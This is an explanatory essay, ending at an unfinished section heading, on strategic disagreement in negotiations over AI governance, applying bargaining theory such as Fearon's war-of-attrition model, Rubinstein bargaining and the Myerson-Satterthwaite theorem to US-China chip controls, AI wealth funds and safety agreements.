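# Strategic disagreement in negotiations over AI governance

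## The bargaining problem in rules for advanced AI

Strategic disagreement means disputing a compromise that one would accept if pressed, in order to get better terms. Diplomats know it from trade and arms talks, and it also arises in negotiations over AI governance, meaning the laws, treaties, company agreements and technical standards that shape how people build and use AI. A party to such a negotiation is any state, company, group or person whose agreement the others seek or who can obstruct the agreement. A compromise is a proposed set of rules that every party prefers to no agreement, though each would prefer different terms.

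The stakes are highest for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Negotiators usually present rules for it as safety rules, but a rule about who may train the largest models or buy the chips for them also affects who will be rich and powerful once those models are in use. A party can therefore want a rule because it improves safety and still fight over the wording to get a larger share of that wealth and power.

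The United States and China ran into this problem in 2024, when a large American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated the worry about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The suspicion is understandable, because a limit proposed by the leading country may preserve its lead.

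### What a rule about AI divides

Computing power is the most visible item in the bargaining because governments already ration it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rule. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days after the rule appeared and called for closer coordination on AI safety. These positions are consistent, because China can want both protection from dangerous systems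 and more chips. A safety agreement that fixed the chip limits in place would require China to give up the additional chips in exchange for that protection.

Income is the item that voters notice. According to Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and Governor Gavin Newsom of California have all proposed a US public fund that would hold shares in AI companies. Under Altman's plan, six large companies would hand over 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion. Sanders wants 50%, which would bring in about $8 trillion if his plan covered the same companies at the same valuations. Both men favour a fund, but they would then differ by about $7 trillion on its size. Mint's *Safety net cue* notes that Anthropic has committed 5% of its own shares to a "public benefit fund".

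A fund that pays dividends to Americans leaves out everyone else, and other governments have begun to make claims of their own. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has told two ministries to study an AI wealth fund for Malaysians, and his government already attaches conditions to foreign AI investment. He said the conditions on a $15 billion Google investment included about $146 million for water infrastructure and advanced AI training for 1,000 young people, according to Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026).

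Control of the system may be worth more than chips or dividends. At the extreme, it brings a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to take control of nearly all future resources. Rivals could avoid a race for that lead by building one system together, but they would then have to agree on what it is for. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that developers could balance their goals in a joint system in many ways, and could also split the equity in many ways. They can therefore bargain over the system's values separately from money. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal meant to be neutral, under which a superintelligence would do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and thought longer. Even this proposal leaves open which people count.

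The last item is claims on resources that nobody uses yet. If advanced AI makes large-scale expansion into space possible, an early rule could decide who owns the resources there. In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, the research organisation Forethought imagines a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy after explosive growth in machine intelligence. Forethought uses the case to argue that people would all do better by jointly funding things that everyone values. The thought experiment assumes equal shares, but the parties in a real negotiation would have to bargain for them.

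It is debatable how much weight such distant claims deserve, but the point about division does not depend on them, since chips and shares are already under negotiation. *Public policy and superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) lists four considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy: efficiency, allocation, population and process. A negotiator who treats a draft rule as purely a question of efficiency, and ignores allocation, will misread the other parties.

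### Several agreements that are all better than none

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard definition of a bargaining problem in international talks. Following John Nash and Thomas Schelling, he wrote that a bargaining problem exists when the parties would prefer any of several workable agreements to no agreement, but rank those agreements differently. He added that such problems have two other features in practice. The parties bargain over time, either by trading offers and counteroffers or by holding out, which means refusing terms and waiting for the other side to concede. Each side is also usually unsure of the worst terms the other would accept, which leaves room for bluffing.

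A bargaining problem exists only if some agreement beats the status quo for everyone and the parties rank the possible agreements differently. Without the first condition there is nothing to bargain over, and without the second the parties only need to find the agreement they all rank highest. Ignorance can have nearly the same effect as a shared ranking. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that AI developers have less reason to fight over the choice of arrangement if they cannot tell which one will favour them.

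Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) uses an invented example to show where the benefit of agreement comes from. Two groups race to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each group values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has a 50% chance of winning. The expected value of fighting is therefore 0.5 × 100 = 50 for each group.

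That 50 is a party's fallback, what it gets if there is no agreement. Bargaining theorists call the pair of fallbacks, here (50, 50), the disagreement point.

The welfarists then offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some specimens of everything and add robot animals and simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that each group would find this about 60% as good as total victory, so each would have a certain 60 instead of a gamble worth 50. The surplus, meaning the amount agreement adds to the groups' total compared with their fallbacks, is 120 − 100 = 20.

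The surplus exists because the two groups care most about different things, so each can give up what matters little to it and much to the other. But they can still disagree about which deal to make, because 60 each is only one of many deals that both would prefer to fighting. Tomasik illustrates the possible deals with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − w²/100 when the welfarists get w. In the even race, the best deal the ecologists can get on this curve gives them 75 and leaves the welfarists with their fallback of 50. The best deal the welfarists can get gives them about 71 and leaves the ecologists with 50. Every deal between these two is better for both groups than fighting, but one group can gain only at the other's expense, which is the bargaining problem Fearon describes.

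Tomasik's figures are stipulated, and he notes that the gain disappears if the two aims are mutually exclusive and neither side minds risk. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would be indifferent between a sure split of the resources and a gamble for all of them with matching odds. Someone who thinks the value of a mind grows with the square of the matter in it would even prefer the gamble. If M is all the available matter, an even chance of getting it is worth M²/2 to that person, while a guaranteed half is worth only (M/2)² = M²/4. Tomasik thinks such parties are rare. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is likewise more hopeful about partial moral agreement combined with trade or compromise than about everyone coming to share the right values.

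### Four reasons for rejecting a compromise

Suppose the ecologists turn down the offer of 60 each. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell why they refused, and the right response depends on the reason.

They may not have the values the welfarists assumed. If they value only living predators in living forests, the robots and simulations are worth nothing to them, so the package may be worth less than 50 and adding more robots will not help. Tomasik mentions research suggesting that people become less willing to compromise on sacred values when offered money, but can become more willing when the other side gives up something it holds sacred.

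The two groups may disagree about the facts. Perhaps they doubt that the simulations will work, or they overrate their own chances. If each group believes it has a 70% chance of winning the race, each will insist on at least 70, and no point on Tomasik's curve gives both that much. A compromise would still produce a surplus, but neither side recognizes it. Something similar may hold between the United States and China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Evidence can in principle settle such disagreements, though Tomasik concedes that political disputes about facts tend to turn into disputes about values.

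Alternatively, the ecologists' fallback may really be better than the deal. If their true chance of winning is 80%, fighting is worth 80 to them, and given their values they are right to refuse a deal worth 60. An agreement can also have later consequences that make it worse than it looks. Fearon describes a state that would gain from a deal today but fears that its rival would gain more and later use the added strength against it. He found little evidence of this fear in the trade disputes that other scholars had attributed to it. The fear is more plausible with AI, since a modest lead in capability might grow into a decisive one.

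The remaining possibility is that the ecologists hope for better terms. They know that 60 is more than 50 and would sign if they had to. But they suspect that the welfarists would settle for 52, which on Tomasik's curve would leave the ecologists 73, so they attack the offer and wait.

The ecologists' disagreement is strategic only in the last case, where they reject the offer in the hope of better terms. In the other cases, they reject it because they sincerely believe it is wrong, unsafe or worse than no agreement, even if the other side considers it a compromise.

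Fearon complains that scholars who study failed talks often conclude that the states had no common interest, when the states may have been rejecting current offers in the hope of a better one later. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat every refusal as a tactic. Talks can also be slow without any state refusing an offer. Fearon lists complexity, scientific disagreement and the time it takes to build a domestic coalition as other causes of delay.

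A government's statements rarely make clear why it opposes AI rules. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump agreed with Xi on a channel for alerts about AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that in November he warned that regulation could harm innovation and said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. The first remark concerns the fallback, since the leading country may do better without rules. The warning about innovation expresses a belief about what regulation does. But a president who meant to accept some rules eventually, and wanted favorable terms, could also make both remarks.

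### Agreeing on terms and keeping to them

Fearon separates the bargaining phase, in which the parties choose among possible agreements, from the enforcement phase, in which each may be tempted to cheat on the agreement they chose. The enforcement phase is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both parties do better if both comply than if both cheat, but each gains for a while by cheating alone. A party that holds out during bargaining wants different terms, while a party that cheats breaks terms it has already accepted. Inspectors can help against cheating, but they can't settle who should get the larger share.

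How much enforcement an AI agreement needs depends on what it requires. If developers agree only to make their systems compatible, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects the agreement largely to enforce itself, because whoever deviates also loses. But a developer that breaks an agreement to hold back capabilities may pull ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of rules built into AI chips, considers the possibility that even a short violation could bring a decisive strategic advantage before others can respond. If key states believed this, agreements that rely only on verification would become unstable and dangerous, while rules enforced by the hardware would be more stable.

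The two phases affect each other. Fearon argues that if nobody expects an agreement to hold, nobody has a reason to bargain seriously, and a state can refuse forever or concede everything at once with no intention of complying. An easy concession is therefore weak evidence of good faith. Fearon also expects states in this position to sign vague commitments for political purposes. This may apply to the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". It may have been easy to reach because it left little to divide between the two countries, and perhaps also because each side expects to interpret it for itself.

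Lopsided terms can also make an agreement less likely to last. In Fearon's model, when two parties would suffer equally from having no agreement, an even deal is the easiest to enforce, because the party that gets less from an uneven deal has more reason to break it. When parties expect an agreement to last, good terms are worth more, so they are more tempted to hold out for them. Fearon models this as a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both parties and continues until one accepts the other's terms.

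Negotiators of a rule for advanced AI must first work out what each side, including their own, would gain or lose by refusing to agree. They can then judge whether an objection is strategic or sincere. They must also decide who gets a say, a share or a veto, and what happens if the talks fail, since that determines each side's fallback. Finally, they must choose when to settle and write terms that reduce the benefit of holding out.

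## Working out what a party gains by refusing

### When an objection pays

Suppose a party has an offer worth s to it and a fallback worth d. It can accept the offer, or it can object and demand better terms. With probability q the objection succeeds and the party gets s + g, where g is the extra value it wins. Otherwise the talks collapse and it gets d. Objecting also uses up staff time, lobbying effort and goodwill worth a fixed amount k, whether or not it succeeds.

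Accepting is worth s, and objecting is worth q(s + g) + (1 − q)d − k. Objecting is therefore the better choice when

qg − (1 − q)(s − d) > k.

On the left, qg is the expected gain from better terms, and the amount subtracted from it is the expected loss of what the party could have had by signing.

In an illustrative case, the offer is worth s = 40, the fallback d = 35 and the possible extra g = 10, with a chance of success q = 0.4 and a cost of objecting k = 5. The expected gain is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the expected loss is 0.6 × (40 − 35) = 3. Objecting therefore brings in 1 but costs 5, so the party accepts. If every stake is ten times larger (s = 400, d = 350, g = 100) and the cost of objecting is still 5, objecting brings in 10. The party now objects, although its chance of success and the proportions of the offer are unchanged.

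Much of the cost of objecting is fixed. Sending a delegation to dispute a clause costs about the same whether the clause is worth a million dollars or a billion. If AI companies became ten times as valuable, the $7 trillion gap between Sam Altman's and Bernie Sanders's plans for a public fund would grow to about $70 trillion, but the cost of campaigning against either plan would probably rise much less.

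Larger stakes cannot make every objection worthwhile, however. Rearranging the condition gives the lowest chance of success at which objecting pays:

q = (s − d + k)/(s − d + g).

In the small example the threshold is 10/15, or 67%. Multiplying the stakes by ten lowers it to 55/150, or 37%. As the stakes grow, the fixed loss from objecting matters less and the threshold approaches 5/15, or 33%. A party that puts its chances at 30% should accept at any scale. The same test applies to Tomasik's ecologists, who have an offer worth 60 and a fallback worth 50, and hope for a deal worth 73. Even if objecting brought no such loss, they should refuse only if they see at least a 10/23 chance, about 43%, that the welfarists will give way.

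A bigger prize encourages a party to object, while a worse fallback discourages it. Suppose that in the larger example a failure of the talks would lead to a dangerous race, so that the fallback is worth 100 instead of 350. Objecting then has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 300 = −140, and the party should sign. A negotiator who knows only that the stakes in AI are high therefore can't predict much about how hard the other side will bargain. If two governments want the same safety rule, the one less afraid of having no rule can bargain harder because it risks less by refusing.

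The condition assumes that a failed objection ends the talks, but often the other side just repeats its offer. If b is the probability that objecting causes a collapse, the condition becomes qg − b(s − d) > k. With b = 0.1, objecting in the larger example is worth 35 instead of 10, before subtracting the fixed cost. When refusals rarely end the talks, a party has good reason to object to terms it intends to accept.

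### Why full information predicts immediate agreement

So far q has been a guess, but its value depends on the other side, which is making the same calculation. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard treatment of this problem in 1982, and Fearon credits him with the first successful formal model of bargaining over time.

In Rubinstein's model, two parties, A and B, divide a fixed total, say 100. A proposes a division and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, a round passes and B makes a proposal, which A can accept or refuse, and so on without limit. Both parties prefer to have their share sooner. Suppose that anything received one round later is worth 90% as much.

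Let x be what the proposer keeps. If B refuses A's offer, B becomes the proposer and keeps x one round later, which is worth 0.9x to B today. A has to offer B that much and has no reason to offer more. A therefore keeps x = 100 − 0.9x, which gives x = 100/1.9, or about 52.6. B accepts the remaining 47.4, because getting 52.6 in the next round would be worth the same 47.4 now.

A's small advantage comes from proposing first, and it shrinks as the rounds get shorter. If a round of delay reduces values by only 1%, the split is 50.25 to 49.75. Differences in patience matter more. If a round of delay leaves A with 90% of the value but B with only 80%, A gets 71.4 when it proposes first and 64.3 when B does. B accepts worse terms because it would lose more by waiting, even though the two sides agree without delay.

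The parties agree immediately because each can work out what a refusal would lead to. The proposer offers just enough that the other side would gain nothing by refusing. Any division they might reach later would also be worth more to both if they agreed on it today. Fearon notes that in models of this type, parties typically agree at once whatever their discount rate (the rate at which they mark down future benefits).

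Real negotiations can last for years, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail. The parties may not know how much the other side would accept, and they may also be unable to make the intermediate offers the model depends on. A government that has spent a year getting its ministries and industries to back one draft can't easily produce another, and Fearon gives this as a reason states may end up waiting for each other to back down.

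### Waiting for the other side to concede

Fearon models that situation as a war of attrition. Only two deals are possible between parties A and B, one favouring each. Until one party gives in, each loses c a year. From then on, the party that held out gets H a year and the party that conceded gets a smaller amount, L. Both discount the future at a rate r, so receiving 1 a year for ever is worth 1/r today.

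A delay can arise only if neither party can predict when the other will concede. If A knew that B would concede next March, A would wait until March. B would then concede now, since it would lose anyway and waiting would only harm it. A can still know the rate at which B is likely to concede, written λ.

Consider A's choice over a short interval dt. The chance that B concedes in that interval is λdt, and if B does, A gets H instead of L for ever, a gain worth (H − L)/r. To take that chance, A gives up the L a year that it could have by conceding and also pays c, so waiting costs (L + c)dt. If the expected gain were larger than the cost, A would never concede, and B would have no reason to wait. If the cost were larger, A would concede immediately. The standoff can continue only if the two are equal:

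λ(H − L)/r = L + c, and so λ = r(L + c)/(H − L).

A concedes at the same rate, because B has the same payoffs and faces the same choice.

In an example with invented numbers, the better deal is worth 60 a year, the worse deal 40 and the cost of delay is 10. At a discount rate of 0.10, each side concedes at a rate of 0.10 × 50/20 = 0.25 a year. Either side can end the standoff, so the combined rate is 0.5 a year and the average delay is 1/0.5 = 2 years. At a discount rate of 0.02, each side concedes at a rate of 0.05 a year and the average delay is 10 years. The chance of still having no agreement after five years is about 8% at the higher discount rate and 61% at the lower one.

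Patience lengthens the standoff because it makes the better deal more valuable. An extra 20 a year is worth 200 today at the higher discount rate and 1,000 at the lower one. Cooperation theorists had expected patience to help, since parties who care about the future are easier to hold to an agreement.

Waiting also cancels out everything the parties could expect to gain from it. At a discount rate of 0.10, conceding today is worth 40/0.10 = 400. A party that holds out has an even chance of getting the deal worth 600 instead, so it could expect 500 if there were no delay. The delay lowers that by 100 on average, to 400, the same as conceding on the first day. Together the parties expect 800, when they could have had 1,000 by settling at once. At the lower discount rate, they expect 4,000 out of a possible 5,000. The loss is a fifth in both cases because the parties who wait ten years mind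 waiting less. Bystanders may be less patient, and if the deal is a safety rule for AI, they go without its protection for ten years instead of two.

Fearon's formula gives the same average delays as the illustration. He measures payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, calls the two deals x and y, and gives the average delay as (x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]), where r is the discount rate and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs of delay. Setting x = 0.6, y = 0.4 and both costs to 0.1 gives 2 years at a discount rate of 10% and 10 years at 2%. In his own numerical example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, measured from the situation without agreement, compared with 40% in the illustration (70 against 50). With a discount rate of 10%, his states settle within a year about 63% of the time, and the average delay is one year. When both sides face the same payoffs, the average delay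 is this percentage divided by twice the discount rate, which gives 0.4/0.2 = 2 years for the illustration and 0.2/0.2 = 1 year for Fearon's example.

These figures describe the slowest outcome the model allows. In other equilibria, one side may concede at the start, so the average delay is shorter. The model also requires that both deals would hold once signed. If only one would hold, Fearon argues, there is nothing to bargain over, and the side that prefers the other deal concedes at once. Suppose a party in the illustration could gain 150 a year by cheating until it was caught, and cooperation would then end for good. At a discount rate of 0.10, even the party with the worse deal would comply if the other could detect cheating and respond within about 3.7 years. AI may not fit this part of the model if even a short violation could bring a decisive lead.

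The formula is a poor guide to who will win. B's rate of conceding depends on A's cost of delay, since it has to be just high enough to keep A waiting. If A's cost of delay rises from 10 to 30 while B's stays at 10, B concedes at 0.35 a year and A still concedes at 0.25. A then wins 58% of the time even though it suffers more from the delay, which is hard to believe of real diplomacy. Fearon has another version in which each state knows only its own cost of delay and, as one would expect, the state with the lower cost holds out longer. Patience still lengthens the delay in that version.

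A risk that the talks will collapse has much the same effect as impatience. Suppose that at the discount rate of 0.02 the talks also had an 8% chance per year of breaking down for good, leaving both sides to bear the losses from delay forever. Each side would then concede at a rate of 0.25 a year, as it did at a discount rate of 0.10. The talks would last only 1.7 years on average, but about one time in seven they would collapse. Fearon describes a similar pressure in talks among several states, where the others may make a deal without the one that holds out. When Britain slowed the negotiations over the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany kept raising the prospect of a free trade area of their own.

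The assumption that only two deals are possible is the easiest to attack. In the illustration, both parties would do better by splitting the difference, since an equal split of 50 a year each would give both 500, while they can expect only 400 from waiting. Fearon admits that bargaining theory leaves it unclear whether patience would still cause delay if they could split the difference. With full information they would probably settle at once, as in Rubinstein's model. When they are uncertain about each other, they agree quickly in some models and return to a war of attrition in others. The model therefore fits an issue that is hard to divide, such as whose inspectors enter a data centre, better than it fits a sum of money.

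In Fearon's model, states also settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will be short-lived. A computing threshold above which developers must report a training run may be obsolete in three years, while a rule about who owns resources in space might last indefinitely. Under this model, negotiators have reason to expect much harder bargaining over ownership, even though the threshold is more urgent.

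### Evidence from arms and trade talks

Fearon's main historical case is the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s. Both governments expected to face each other for a long time, and both found the race expensive. The race went on, even though cooperation theory predicts that governments in this position will look for ways to verify an agreement and then cooperate.

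In a memo of June 1955, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely. He wrote that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon takes the memo as a clear statement of war-of-attrition reasoning. Dulles knew the arms race was costly, but he expected the Soviets to back down first and thought the eventual terms would be worth the cost.

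The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had studied the same talks and concluded instead that most American officials preferred the risk of an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. If so, there was no bargaining problem, because their fallback was better than any deal. Fearon answers that this may describe the arms talks on their own, but that Dulles and President Eisenhower saw the wider Cold War as a contest of endurance. The memo supports him, since preserving bargaining power makes little sense unless one wants to bargain eventually. But Evangelista also held that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not see the arms race as a burden and could block concessions. Fearon concedes that if Eisenhower could not have overruled them, the policy would have been the same without Dulles's reasoning.

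Fear of cheating also held up the arms talks. The Soviets refused to admit inspectors because they expected spying. In the early 1960s, reconnaissance satellites made it possible to count missiles without inspectors. The two governments then argued over how many anti-missile systems each could have, where to put them and which offensive missiles to count. Fearon considers these questions the main obstacles to SALT I, the arms agreement of 1972. If AI follows the same course, better ways to verify what developers are doing will make serious negotiation possible, and the hard bargaining over terms will begin then.

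In trade, Fearon looks at rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The Kennedy Round ended in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. According to John W. Evans's history of the round, which Fearon quotes, the Americans delayed their final compromise until they were sure they could get nothing more from the Europeans. The other governments thought the United States could not accept a failure and would eventually concede more. They probably gave up that hope because the US administration did not ask Congress for an extension. In the Uruguay Round, negotiators let such deadlines pass three times while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. The deadline in that round may have been less convincing from the start because the law behind it already provided for a two-year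 extension.

The trade rounds are good evidence that governments hold out for concessions when they expect an agreement to bind them. They are weaker evidence that bargaining is a bigger obstacle than cheating. As Fearon points out, governments that expect cheating seldom begin serious talks, so a sample of serious talks will contain few cases in which cheating was the main worry.

The more surprising claim, that patience causes delay, has less support. Fearon compares disputes by how long the parties would expect a settlement to last. Russia and Japan have argued over the Kuril Islands for decades, losing trade and investment, and civil wars often drag on, while governments quickly agree on joint intervention in currency markets or on a peacekeeping mission. The pattern fits his model, but these disputes differ in many other ways. A faction that gives up its weapons after a civil war may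 be unable to punish a rival that breaks the settlement, and this alone could prolong the fighting. Fearon calls his assessment preliminary and says that leaders' discount rates are hard to measure. His cases show that governments do wait for the other side to give in, and lose a lot by waiting, but his formula is not a reliable way to forecast when they will settle.

### Whether abundance removes the reason to fight

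All these calculations assume that a party cares about getting the larger share. Some people who expect very powerful AI think that this assumption will soon be out of date. If AI makes everyone many times richer, they argue, even the smaller share will be more than enough, and nobody will have a reason to fight for the larger one.

This is correct for some parties. Someone who wants 50 units of resources and has no use for more would prefer 60% of 100 units to 40%, because 40 units are too few. If the total is 1,000 units, the shares are 600 and 400, and either is more than enough. H and L are then equal, so the person gains nothing by objecting and has no reason to wait.

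Someone who values every additional unit equally and faces a fixed cost of objecting is more likely to object in the richer world, where the difference between the two shares is 200 units instead of 20. In the war of attrition, multiplying both deals by ten while keeping the other cost of delay at 10 raises the average wait from 2 years to about 2.4. The prize grows tenfold, but so does the income each side forgoes by not conceding.

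Many people probably fall between these extremes. If someone values each doubling of resources equally, getting 60% instead of 40% is worth the same to them whether the total is 100 units or a billion, because the larger share is always one and a half times the smaller. Growth in the total then doesn't ease or worsen the dispute.

Growth can still discourage refusals if it depends on an agreement, because the offer then becomes more valuable while the fallback stays the same, and a party that refuses risks losing more. But a country or company that expects to build advanced AI with or without a deal will expect its fallback to improve too, so the promise of abundance gives it no reason to sign.

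Whether people's wants are soon met depends on what they want. An unnamed commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Yudkowsky's proposal, agrees that enormous growth would make conflict a non-issue for people who want only "to live happy, normal lives". But many people also have preferences about the world beyond their own lives, and the commenter argues that these are almost bound to conflict, since satisfying any of them takes resources. The commenter also says that these preferences matter most to an altruist who adds up value across the whole world.

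Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists are people of this kind. An ecologist who has every personal comfort may still want a distant planet to have forests full of predators. The welfarist wants the planet to have no such forests, so each new planet gives them another thing to disagree about.

The commenter's reply does not show that such people must fight, because others may lose little by satisfying a preference about the world. Arbital gives the example of animal protection: few people would gain much from harming animals once a superintelligence could provide for them in other ways, so a small group that cared strongly could prevail. But the page also describes a hypothetical world in which 90% of people would enjoy owning artificial people as slaves so much that their wishes outweighed the minority's horror. Extra resources would not settle that dispute, since the minority objects to what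 the others do with their share, and a richer majority could own more slaves.

Shared growth cannot satisfy a government's wish to be ahead. If AI made both the United States and China ten times richer, a government that wanted its people to live well would have less to fight about, but one that wanted to stay in the lead would still want terms that kept it there, because only one country can be ahead.

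## Telling strategic objections from sincere ones

When a party objects that a draft rule is unsafe, a safer draft may win it over if the objection is sincere. But if the party is after a larger share, a better offer only teaches it that objecting works. The negotiator can't reliably tell which is true by asking for the worst terms the party would accept, because only the party knows the answer and it has a reason to lie.

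### Why asking does not work

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why governments that want to avoid a war don't tell each other what they would fight over. In his model, state A decides how much to take from state B, and B then accepts the loss or goes to war. If A knew how much B would tolerate, it would take that much and there would be no war. Since A doesn't know, it has to weigh a bigger gain against a bigger risk of war.

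Suppose B can make an announcement before A makes its demand. If A would demand less after hearing that B was ready to fight, B would say so whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that if B loses nothing by making the announcement, and A does not pick its demand at random, A will demand the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war will stay the same.

A regulator might ask AI companies how long a safety test could last before they moved their work abroad. If short answers led to a short test, a company that could accept six months would say six weeks. A company with a real limit of six weeks would give the same answer, so the regulator could not tell them apart.

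The incentive to exaggerate also hurts parties that are telling the truth. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. According to Fearon, such warnings had little effect because Germany's leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Jagow, the German secretary of state, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg avoided asking Britain directly what it would do because he did not want to reveal how strongly Germany was backing Austria.

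Sometimes a party can prove its strength only by revealing information that would weaken it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

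An AI developer with a strong fallback may be in a similar position. It could prove that it doesn't need a deal by showing rivals its best unreleased model and the methods used to train it, but this would help them catch up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence, though its author thinks their inability to commit to a settlement is the greater danger.

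Fearon acknowledges that in some settings a costless statement can show that a party is willing to negotiate seriously. Parties that meet often in similar disputes may also have a reputation to protect, which can make their statements more credible.

### What exaggeration costs

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no procedure that makes honesty the best strategy for both sides can secure every worthwhile deal, even for a simple sale.

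In Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting, a seller has one indivisible object and a buyer may pay money for it. Each knows its own value for the object but not the other's. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a known range. The ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale would benefit both. Both parties are risk-neutral, either can stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

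The proof covers every procedure because of a result called the revelation principle. Whatever the rules of a bargaining game, a broker could ask both parties for their values in confidence and then make the moves they would have made themselves. Neither party would gain by lying to the broker, since the broker already bluffs on its behalf. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to show that no procedure that gives both parties reason to be honest works.

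*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a game that shows how large the loss can be. A seller and a buyer each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise there is no sale. In one case, each party's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

An honest seller would write down its true value, v. But it can ask slightly more at almost no cost, because the only sales it loses are those at a price barely above v, which would have brought almost no profit. On every other sale, it gains half the increase. It should raise its price p until the two effects balance. In the equilibrium where each party's price is a linear function of its value, the buyer's offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/12 and 3/4. The balance is then

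p − v = (3/4 − p)/2, and so p = 2v/3 + 1/4.

The left side is the profit lost when a higher price just prevents a sale, and the right side is the gain from all the sales that still go through. By the same reasoning, a buyer with value w offers 2w/3 + 1/12.

If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, any price in between would benefit both. But the seller asks 0.52, the buyer offers 0.48, and they do not trade. In general, the buyer's offer reaches the seller's price only if the buyer values the object at least 1/4 more than the seller does. The chance of this is 9/32, and the average gain from a sale is then 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64 (about 0.141). If they traded whenever the buyer valued the object more, the chance of a sale would be 1/2 and the average gain 1/3, for an expected gain of 1/6 (about 0.167). Exaggeration therefore prevents 44% of the worthwhile sales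 but loses only 16% of the possible gain, because the sales it prevents are the least valuable ones.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary procedure does better in this case without outside money. An outsider who wanted every worthwhile sale to go through would have to contribute at least 1/6, which equals the expected gain from all those sales.

*The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments with the game. Participants captured a large part of the gains and bid broadly as the linear equilibrium predicts. Larsen, Li and colleagues (2021) examined offers in seven real settings, from used cars to international trade tariffs, and found that people favour splitting the difference between the last two offers. This habit rewards exaggeration. If the other side's offer stays the same, a party that asks for 10 more can expect to end up with about 5 more, provided the talks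 don't break down.

A negotiator can sometimes remove the incentive to lie by offering fixed terms. If everyone knows that the seller's value is below 0.4 and the buyer's is above 0.6, both sides gain from a fixed price of 0.5, and neither can get a better price by lying. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another case, in which the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 then produces a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Similarly, governments that all knew they would be better off with a particular safety rule could vote yes or no on a fixed draft, if they could resist reopening it.

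The theorem applies less directly to talks that cover many subjects and involve little cash. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) points out that international agreements cover several connected policy issues, while the classic model has a single object. If the theorem's lesson carries over, exaggeration is most likely to prevent AI agreements from which the parties would gain little, and less likely to prevent an agreement to avert a disaster that both sides fear.

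### Exaggeration among many people

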